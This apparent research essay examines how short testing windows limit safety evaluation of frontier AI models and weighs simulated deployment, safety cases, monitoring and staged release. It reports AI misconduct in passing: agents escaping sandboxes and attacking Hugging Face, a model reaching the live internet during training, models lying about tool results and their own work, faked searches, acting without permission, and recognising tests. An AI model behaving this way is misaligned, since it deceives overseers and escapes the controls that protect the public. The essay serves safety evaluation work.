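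OpenAI runs some tests that take longer than the time outside testers typically get. In one, OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack a widely used browser but gave it no ideas. The model produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, bringing the total to 41 hours. Such set-up mistakes are normal, and a plan that allows just enough time for each run will run late when they happen.

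Even these runs took less than two days, and OpenAI notes that longer runs could bring out behavior that its tests didn't. The company had 27 days, but it might not have used them to test tasks as long as those customers may later give the model.

Another reply is that automation saves time. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said in 2025 that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. In one test of Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, too many for people to check by hand in a few weeks. Its monitors flagged serious misconduct about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

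But someone still has to check that an automated test works as intended. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The test had little to do with severe risks, but the correction suggests that checking results can take longer than getting them, and that some of the checking happened after the release.

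Developers also say that outsiders can start testing before the model is finished. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the checkpoints it gives testers are nearly identical to the final model, while a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice. Both may be right, depending on the test. A few more days of training are unlikely to teach a model much virology, so early results on biological knowledge will probably still hold. But developers often use late training to change a model's behavior, so early results on it may no longer apply.

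Outside testers usually can't verify for themselves that the checkpoint they assess represents the model to be released. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment and had to take OpenAI's word that the one it reported on was "the representative launch candidate".

### What the companies don't disclose

Outsiders can't calculate the time between finishing and releasing most models, because developers rarely publish when a model was finished. Testing of Astra had begun by early August, but outsiders can't tell how much the model changed between then and 3 September. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most of its staff can use them for coding, but it doesn't say how long either stage lasts.

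Astra's system card also includes results from SecureBio and from Irregular, a company that tests hacking abilities, but OpenAI doesn't state how long either had access. SecureBio's four days are public only because it follows a voluntary standard that calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions. The only duration for Google in miclchen's list is "a number of weeks", for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

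Companies' general descriptions of their safety testing don't show how long it took. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic said it had done extensive safety testing before releasing Fable 5.2. "Extensive" could mean two weeks or three months. It would help a lot if companies published four dates for each model: when they finished the final version, when staff began to use it, and when outside testers gained and lost access. These dates wouldn't reveal how to build the model, although a rival might learn something about the company's schedule.

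### Why testers accept so little time

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse. Even a cooperative developer can leave testers little time. Anthropic itself wrote of "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround" in the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

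Testers have little leverage. If talks about access fail, the company can usually release the model anyway, and the tester has nothing to test. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. A tester who demands four weeks with one model may not be offered access to the next.

METR has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It takes no other payment from the companies and says that it controls its own research methods. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. The need to stay on good terms is more likely to make a tester reluctant to ask for something, such as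 another two weeks of testing, than to change its findings.

Preparation is expensive too, and testers often have to pay for it before they know how much access they will get. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require buying unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. That expense is hard to justify for a model that testers may have for only four days.

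Testers' reputations give them some power, since a company that wants to cite an outside assessment needs someone credible to provide it. Apollo refused to provide one for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reported the refusal in its system card but released the model anyway. Refusals would carry more weight if several testers agreed on a minimum testing period and all declined anything shorter. Some already follow a common standard, but SecureBio went ahead with its assessment of Astra while disclosing that its time fell short of that standard.

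## How far testing can be shortened

Outside testers can rarely get more time, so they have to do more with the time they have. Premise 4 is that they can't shorten an adequate assessment enough to fit that time. They can try to shorten it by doing many long runs at the same time, or by replacing some of them with something quicker.

### Running many tests at once

Extra computers save a lot of time when a test programme consists of many separate runs. For OWE-Bench, the engineering tests described earlier, Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 tasks, or 2,912 runs in total. If every run had used its full time limit, one computer running them one at a time would have needed 3.3 years. With a computer for every run, they would have taken at most 18 hours, the longest limit for any task.

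Adding more computers cannot shorten the longest run, because each step depends on the steps before it. Faster computers help somewhat. At the longer time limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish, so running those commands twice as fast would make a run about a quarter shorter.

Testers could also give a model half the time and twice as many attempts. Cole and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks, scoring the starting solution as 0 and the estimated best attainable result as 100. One full-length run beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points when they chose the better run by its score on practice cases. The gap would have been 3.4 points if they had chosen by final score. Replacing long runs with more short ones can therefore understate a dangerous ability.

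### Extrapolating from shorter runs

If a model's score rises by a steady amount each time the time limit doubles, testers can measure it at short limits and extrapolate to longer ones. This would have worked fairly well for the two GPT models in OWE-Bench, which gained roughly 5 points per doubling. It would have failed for the two Claude models, whose gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

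As a result, the ranking of the models changed with the time limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit, so a tester who had only the short runs would have picked the wrong model as the more capable.

The median time limit in OWE-Bench was eight hours. A system working at five times human speed would need 100 hours for a three-month task, or about 3.6 doublings of that limit. Nobody knows whether the gains keep growing over that range. They may well level off, since on two of the tasks the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and only 2 points in the last quarter.

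The limit that testers announce also matters, even if the model never reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Testers who are short of time could use this by announcing the limit that customers will set and stopping the run early. They would then see the beginning of a realistic long run instead of the whole of an unrealistically short one. (This won't matter for every model. GLM-5.3 worked the same hours and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.)

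A different kind of extrapolation divides the long task into stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* proposes stages with a definite test of completion, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the final tests. Testers start the system separately at each stage, with all the earlier work already done, and measure:

qᵢ = P(the system passes stage i, given that the earlier stages are complete)

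Testing four one-day stages in parallel takes one day instead of four. Multiplying the stages' success rates then predicts the success rate for the whole task. If the system completes each stage 90% of the time, it should finish about 66% of full runs. If it finishes only 50%, something about the longer run makes it perform worse, perhaps its own messy earlier work. Testers still need some full-length runs to measure this gap between predicted and actual results, and they would have to measure it separately for misconduct.

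### Starting in the middle of a recorded run

Testing by stages and retesting a late fault both require a way to start a system in the middle of a project. If a model first misbehaves on day 12, testers would like to restart it from day 11 after each repair rather than from day 1.

The software for this exists. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training models on long programming tasks, saves the files and the conversation together after all the commands in a turn have finished, so that both are from the same moment. Each save stores only what has changed since the last one, which makes it practical to save after every turn. For environments that can't save their state, *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) resets the task and repeats the recorded actions. This works only if the same actions always have the same effects and testers can reset everything outside the model.

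A three-month project will often break both conditions. Testers can restore a code repository, but they can't make a colleague forget an email or return a public website to its state three weeks ago. They would have to build imitations, and a model might detect that they aren't real.

It can also be difficult to choose which model's recorded run to use. After a repair, testers have a recording of the same model from before the repair, which is probably close enough. For a new model, they have only an older model's recording, and the new model might never have got into that situation. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail at long security tasks, similarly warns that a branch of a test provides little evidence about a behavior if agents usually leave the path before reaching that branch. Testers therefore need to know how often a model reaches day 11 in that condition,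 as well as what it does from there.

The first model capable of three-month projects will be harder to test, because there will be no good recording of an earlier model doing one. Testers could use a human team's project history, but the model would be continuing work that looks quite unlike its own.

### Simulating deployment from past use

OpenAI has tried starting tests midway on a large scale, using ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The model's unreleased successor then wrote the reply.

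An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehavior. For each known kind, an AI grader with fixed instructions counted how often it occurred, and that rate served as the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader measured the rate in real use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. It left out business customers, developers who connect to the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files.

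The tests on the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, although their measurement window implies a release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

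They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only nine of the 20 kinds. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as favorable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the simpler method.

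| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Better than the previous model's rates? | Better than the difficult prompts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered 6 March | No clear evidence (p = 0.64) | No clear evidence (p = 0.13) |
| Revised 20 April | No clear evidence (p = 0.20) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | No clear evidence (p = 0.66) | Narrowly (p = 0.047) |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected errors in the figures for both alternatives. They say the last result shouldn't count as confirmation. The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones a release decision could have used, didn't clearly beat either alternative.

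The simulation did better where behavior had changed. When the real rate of a kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the 13 cases where the difficult prompts also yielded a prediction, the simulation was right 12 times and the prompts 7 times. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the real figure was 207.

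Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. An audit of this kind would still have found the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 cases per 100,000, and their audit of real use found none.

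Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that a conversation begun by an older model distorts the result less than an inaccurate environment does, which is encouraging for midway starts. Testers therefore have a reason to spend money on the environment first.

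The method's simulated conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than specially written tests are. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Models that behave well only when they recognise a test would therefore have much less chance to do this in simulated conversations.

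Every forecast checked against real use concerns a single reply in ChatGPT, not a long run with tools. The researchers also studied about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's own staff, in which a model may call tools hundreds of times. They couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems because it might do the damage they were trying to predict. Instead, they had another model make up plausible tool responses.

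That model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. An AI judge tried to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Without the extra material, it made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

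These continuations are impressively realistic, but that doesn't show that the predictions are right. The researchers forecast GPT-5.5's rates of misconduct in such work but didn't report the actual rates. The longer a new model works, the more likely it is to take a very different path from the original run, which makes that run less useful to the simulator. Simulating the last turn of a recorded run can't show what situation a new model would have reached after three weeks of its own decisions.

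Past use also contains few examples of things users couldn't do before. If customers have never given a model a three-month project, their conversations won't include one. Even for familiar uses, a sample can easily miss very rare failures. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

Outside testers can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough warning. No comparable test has used public records of long projects.

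### Relying on the assessment of an earlier model

In the GPT-5.4 study, using the previous model's rates as estimates for the new model worked about as well overall as the simulation. This supports the quickest method, the comparison with an older model described earlier. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can use this method even if the new model isn't less capable than the older one. If the older model is safe because of its safeguards, the developer can show that the new model is about as capable and reuse the same safeguards.

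Such a comparison takes days, because it relies mostly on automated benchmarks. Testers have to use the same prompts and settings for both models and check that the answers were not in either model's training data. They also have to look for new kinds of ability, because a model that can operate a computer when its predecessor could not may need a separate assessment, even if its benchmark scores are lower.

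Comparing a new model with the previous one works best when little has changed. In the GPT-5.4 study, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from the previous model. Someone who relied on the old rates would have missed that lies about tools had tripled.

Small gains between releases also accumulate. With 67 days between OpenAI's leading models and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, each model's horizon is about 1.5 times as long as the last one's. After five releases it is more than eight times as long. If each assessment relied on the one before, the assessment of the fifth new model would depend on tests of a far weaker system. Some developers deal with this by setting in advance a performance gain or a period of time that triggers a full assessment.

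The same reasoning could save time within a single release if testers could assess a late checkpoint and then show that the final model is close enough to it. The Frontier Model Forum reported in April 2025 that some developers were trying to do this with automated measurements, but that the techniques weren't reliable yet.

### Using AI systems to write tests and read results

AI systems can produce test material quickly. *ATBench* (2026) describes software that generates records of long agent runs. Early in a run, the agent gets something harmless, such as a permission, and the danger comes later, from how the agent uses it. A safe and an unsafe version share the same history and differ only at the dangerous step, so testers can check whether an AI reading the records notices a danger whose cause lies much earlier in the run.

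Producing good tasks takes longer. Domain experts wrote the tasks for OWE-Bench, and around 400 passed the automated checks. Cole and colleagues accepted 26 of them, each after three human reviewers approved it. Even if an AI system had written the 400 overnight, people would still have had to review them to find the good ones. Models have designed tests for METR, but its staff found none of them useful.

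Automation saves the most time in reading runs, since a person could need months to read a single long one. AI reviewers read all 2,912 OWE-Bench runs and looked for attempts to get a high score without doing the work. They found such attempts in 38 runs (1.3%), and people then checked each one. Checking these runs removes false alarms, but it doesn't reveal attempts that the AI reviewers overlooked.

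Signs of harm are easier to overlook in long runs. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a detector for unsafe behavior in such runs, cites studies in which these signs were sparse, came late or were buried in harmless text. Detectors that read only one passage or the final answer missed these signs.

Testers can partly make up for a poor reader with more runs. If the reader misses half of all bad runs at random, 299 runs that look clean show only that the rate of misconduct is below 2%, and testers need about twice as many to show that it is below 1%. But if the reader always misses the same kind of misconduct, more runs will not help. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident worried about this with their own AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol. A sensible precaution is to hide known misconduct in some of the records and count how much the reader finds.

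### What a small budget does to the results

Most of these methods cost money, and testers who run short of it will be tempted to drop the longest tasks first. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out what happens when tests are missing. They take the estimate of a system's danger to be the highest level that any test detects. The probability that this estimate is no higher than y is:

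P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to the true level

Here r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u. If no tests cover the levels between y and the true level, r is zero across that range and so is the integral. The estimate then stays at or below y with probability 1, however dangerous the system has become.

Bova (2025) applied a similar idea to time horizons in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. The model assumes, following Kwa and colleagues, that horizons double every seven months, and it predicts what AI systems can do at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. It also assumes, from the same data, that a task twice as long costs twice as much to run. A full evaluation includes tasks of every length from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When the budget is too small, the simulated testers leave out the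 hardest tasks.

For Astra, with a horizon of 40 hours and the slope used earlier, a full evaluation would need tasks ranging from about 3 hours to 515 hours, or three months of full-time work. If testers use the same number of tasks for each doubling in length, tasks longer than about 260 hours take up half the budget. If they save money by dropping the longest tasks first, halving the budget removes all of those, and a tenth of the budget covers only tasks of up to about 54 hours.

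Bova then simulated how soon testers would notice that a system had passed a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds (misprinted as "220 seconds"). That is about 12 days of continuous time, or a little over seven working weeks. Testers who fitted a METR-style curve noticed on time even with a small budget. Those who used a benchmark score weighted by difficulty noticed late unless they had nearly the full budget, and the smaller their budget, the more likely they were to still not have noticed by 2030. Bova forecasts "substantial" lags but gives no figure in months.

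The fitted curve does well in the simulation partly because the simulated systems succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the testers fit, and real systems may not. METR's wide error margin for Opus 4.6 shows how imprecise an estimate from a fitted curve can be when there are few hard tasks.

The most important input has changed since then. If horizons double every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they reach the threshold in mid-2029. If they double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, they reach it in July 2027. Horizons also grow more during any delay. In six months they grow by a factor of 3.2 at the new rate, compared with 1.8 at the old one.

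The cost assumption also needs checking. It is based on tasks of up to about eight hours. The average OWE-Bench run cost 170 times as much with Astra as with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a budget that is ample for one model may be too small for another. Bova didn't include testers' working time or the length of the evaluation window, but suggests adding them.

### A worked schedule

How much these measures help depends on the order in which the work has to happen. In the following illustrative schedule, which uses invented numbers, a typical run lasts 14 days and the model needs three rounds of testing, with a repair and a retest after each fault. A model working around the clock would take about 14 days to do three months of full-time human work at one and a half times human speed, or ten months of it at five times.

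If L is the length of a run, N the number of runs in a round, M the number of computers and d the days needed to read the results and make repairs, then R rounds take:

T = R × (L × ⌈N/M⌉ + d)

The brackets around N/M mean rounding up. With 299 runs and 100 computers, testers need three batches, so one round takes 42 days. With 299 or more computers, it takes 14 days. Three rounds then take 42 days, which is the full six-week release interval, without counting the time needed to read results and make repairs. At the hourly costs from OWE-Bench, each round of 299 runs would cost about $1.2 million to $2.5 million.

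The table shows what changes if runs are shorter or can start midway, assuming each run has its own computer. The last column adds five days per round for reading and repairs.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Running time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full 14-day runs | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 42 days | 57 days |
| Both retests start midway | 14 days | 2 days | 2 days | 18 days | 33 days |
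| First retest starts midway, last one runs in full | 14 days | 2 days | 14 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Runs last two days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days | 6 days | 21 days |

Only the plan with two-day runs fits into 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. Starting both retests midway through the task cuts the total to less than six weeks, but then nobody has watched the repaired model do the whole task. A repair that stops a fault on day 12 could cause another on day 5. A careful laboratory would want to end with a full-length run, which brings the total back to 45 days. It could finish the first round earlier by testing a checkpoint, if the checkpoint behaves enough like the final model.

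A laboratory can also reduce the number of rounds by spending more money. Once staff have found a fault, they can try several repairs at once on separate computers. If each repair has an independent 50% chance of working, at least one of three will work in 87.5% of cases. More staff and AI readers can shorten the five days between rounds. The laboratory can also pay for tasks, realistic environments and recordings before the model exists.

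Spending more doesn't let a laboratory repair a fault before finding it or check the repair before making it. If a fault appears only near the end of a 14-day run and testers want to see the repaired model complete a run, they need at least two runs in sequence, or 28 days. Premise 4 is therefore true for late faults in slow systems when the window is four weeks or less. It is much weaker for a system that finishes a three-month task in two days, because even three full rounds take only six days of running. The system's speed may matter more than the task's length, and laboratories could measure that speed long before release.

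## Checks before and after the release date

A lab that can't fit long runs and retests into the last weeks before a release could do some of the checking earlier or later. Premise 5 is that neither kind of check can replace the final assessment. Earlier checks take place during training or while only the developer's staff use the model. Later checks depend on giving the model to a few people first, watching what it does, and pausing or withdrawing it if something goes wrong.

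### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a company can endanger the public just by having a powerful AI model, even before releasing it. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run it elsewhere. An employee could misuse it. The model could also pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging the company's research. If staff have already used the model for months, a test in the last weeks before release comes too late to prevent harm during those months.

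Marius Hobbhahn made much the same argument in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. Steven Adler told Transformer that such incidents are like a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. By October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) held a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

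These arguments show that a final assessment isn't enough, but not that laboratories can skip it. METR itself says testing before release is likely necessary because it can prevent harm by outsiders, such as customers who use a model for cybercrime. At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast a model's abilities and not build one that their safeguards can't handle.

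Company rules only partly cover the risks from models that haven't been released. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level, whatever the release plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its assessment of large-scale risks to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. It doesn't seem to cover misuse of internal models by an employee, which is one of METR's main worries.

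Testing before internal use is also under time pressure. A company that wants its researchers to have the new model immediately has as much reason to hurry as one that wants to sell it, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview suggests.

### Reviews and safety cases during development

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began assessing each model throughout its development. Its safety review before each new stage covers both the model and its safeguards. During research, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Once the model has access to more systems, it matters more that the model itself behaves well.

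This can save time at the end if evidence from one review still holds at the next. As with early checkpoints, results about what the model knows are more likely to hold than results about how it behaves, and each stage also gives the model new tasks.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a written argument that continuing is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed safety cases for decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it.

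The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines built on alignment, containment and monitoring. A safety case for a training run could use these to support the claim that the run won't harm anyone outside the company:

- The model is unlikely to try anything harmful, because developers have cleaned up the training tasks and penalised cheating.
- It couldn't get out if it tried, because earlier checkpoints have attacked the sandbox and staff have closed the gaps they found.
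- Someone would notice and stop it, because a live monitor can alert staff and pause the run.

Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises tests and set a threshold at which such recognition blocks further work. Good behavior in tests that a model recognises is poor evidence for the first claim.

If each of these protections fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. But a model skilled enough to escape is probably also harder to catch. If monitoring fails half the time when the other two protections have failed, all three fail one time in 200. A convincing safety case therefore has to show how likely the protections are to fail together, which is much harder than testing each one separately.

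The evidence also goes out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents testing OpenAI's rebuilt research environment still found ways out of the virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but a stronger model may find others.

OpenAI still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't explain how a laboratory can justify using a model internally or releasing it. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases as a process. But a good argument about a training run without internet access is weak evidence about the same model working for three months with access to a customer's email account.

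The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that late tests are still necessary. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive in internal tests than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Any earlier checks by OpenAI hadn't stopped the model from becoming a candidate for release.

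### What limited use can reveal

OpenAI argues for later checks based on its experience with its long-running model. It says test conditions never perfectly match actual use, so no fixed set of tests reveals every behavior in advance. Developers therefore have to find some failures through limited, monitored use and fix them before they widen access.

Internal use can also supply long runs that would be too expensive as tests. Suppose 500 employees each give a new model one long task a week for four weeks. That makes 2,000 runs, which the company would have paid for anyway because it wants the work done. If a serious fault occurs in one run in a thousand, there is an 86% chance that at least one of these runs will contain it, compared with 26% for 299 test runs. A lab that had watched those 2,000 runs closely would have much less to find out in the last two weeks.

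The period of limited use has to last at least as long as the tasks. Trusted organisations had GPT-5.6 Sol for 13 days (312 hours) before its general release. That is enough time for three 100-hour runs in sequence, but not for one three-month task, which would take a model working at human speed 500 hours.

Even in limited use, a model's first failures may be real accidents. OpenAI was lucky that the worst known result of its long-running model's escape was an unwanted post on a public website. OpenAI calls evaluations before deployment essential and doesn't claim that limited use can replace them.

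In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises OpenAI for pausing the model but objects to relying on monitoring for long. If a model will break its restrictions whenever that helps with a task, he argues, catching each attempt doesn't fix the model. He says that using failures to find the underlying problem can work, but patching them one by one leaves "a time bomb".

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 runs and the monitors detect 90 of these. Developers then train the model until the monitors detect no misconduct. The model still misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 runs. That is a big improvement, but the company could easily conclude that the problem is solved and give the model to far more people.

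### What monitoring must deliver

Monitoring can replace part of an assessment only if it covers the runs in which harm might occur, detects failures early enough, and leads someone to stop the model. A weakness in any of these makes the others less useful. If monitors cover 95% of runs, detect 90% of the serious failures in them and stop 90% of those in time, they prevent 77% of serious failures.

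Limited coverage was the main weakness in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training, which the company considered riskiest, and left out some other runs with tools. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. In November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools and most internal and external settings overall, which leaves some use unmonitored.

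OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Once staff decide to stop a research run, the system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

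The whole process can take about an hour. A system working at five times human speed does five hours of human work in that time. This is a small part of a three-month project, but it is enough to delete a database or send stolen files elsewhere.

OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in this replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, when a model in training reached the live internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

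The September result is probably the better evidence, although the event was less serious. OpenAI built its new monitoring after the Hugging Face attack and knew what had happened, so the monitoring's success on records of that attack was unsurprising. Nobody had the September records in advance. But the model was already on the internet when the alert came, so monitoring limited the incident without preventing it.

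Authority to stop a run matters because staff may see an alert and let the run continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. Under the August rule, staff must pause the run if they can't clear a serious alert. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, cites OpenAI as saying it can also take models already on sale offline.

Computing is a modest part of the cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a monitored run uses, though this varies a lot. If prices rise in proportion to computing, a three-month task that costs $1,200 to $2,500 to run would cost another $240 to $500 to monitor.

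Staff time may be scarcer. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs contain serious misconduct, and a monitor flags nine of them but also falsely flags 0.5% of the rest. Staff get nine real alerts and about 500 false ones. At half an hour each, the false alerts take about 250 hours to review, and staff who have seen fifty in a row may dismiss a real one. Developers can reduce false alerts by making monitors less sensitive, but the monitors will then probably miss more misconduct. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

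Good results with today's models may not last. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports Jakub Pachocki's warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, potentially faster than researchers improve their ability to monitor it. A laboratory that plans to rely on monitoring after release therefore has to test beforehand whether its monitors work on the new model. The UK institute ran out of time for part of that test with Astra.

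### When later checks can replace earlier ones

Suppose a released model has a fault that causes a serious failure in a fraction p of runs. Users start N runs a day, the developer notices a fraction q of the failures, and t days pass between noticing the first one and withdrawing the model. The expected number of failures before the withdrawal is:

1/q + N × p × t

If a model does 1,000 runs a day, one run in a thousand fails, half of the failures are noticed and withdrawing the model takes a week, there will be nine failures on average, two by the time one is noticed and seven more during the week. Staged access limited to 50 runs a day reduces the total to about 2.4. Withdrawing the model within an hour reduces it to about two, even at 1,000 runs a day.

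Neither measure gets the total below 1/q, which is at least one. The developer learns of the fault only from a failure, unless a monitor catches one before it does damage. Later checks can therefore replace earlier ones if people can detect the harm, if a single failure does limited and reversible damage, and if the developer can withdraw access. Three examples meet these conditions to very different degrees:

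| Condition | Coding agent in a closed company system | Model with strong hacking ability | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone detects the harm | Usually, but hidden flaws can last | Sometimes only the victim does | Only if outsiders report it |
| Damage is limited | Yes, if the system is really closed | No | Depends on the model's abilities |
| Damage is reversible | Mostly, with good backups | Often not | Depends on the model's abilities |
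| Developer can withdraw access | Yes | Yes | No |

A coding agent in a closed company system works for weeks on a copy of the company's software, without internet access, and engineers review its changes before customers get them. If the agent breaks something, the engineers restore an earlier version. In this case, checks after release could replace most of the full-length runs that a lab has no time for. The lab would still have to test before release whether the system is closed, because OpenAI wrongly believed that its own test environment was.

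Slow detection is the main weakness. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody finds a flaw for 60, it no longer has a clean backup to restore. Stopping the agent halfway through a change to a large database can also do damage, so staff may hesitate to stop it. If the company is an AI laboratory, the damage may spread into its next model. Transformer describes how a model that writes research code could alter some numbers or hide inconvenient results without doing anything dramatic.

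One customer could use a model with strong hacking ability to break into a hospital, and withdrawing the model afterwards wouldn't get the patients' records back. The laboratory has to test for this ability before anyone outside gets the model, so that it knows whether it needs special precautions. In response to preliminary results from Astra, OpenAI expanded its tests of safeguards and tightened security during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

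Staged access helps mainly by selecting users who are less likely to cause harm. Anthropic was the first AI company to take this approach with a new model when it limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). OpenAI restricts its more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

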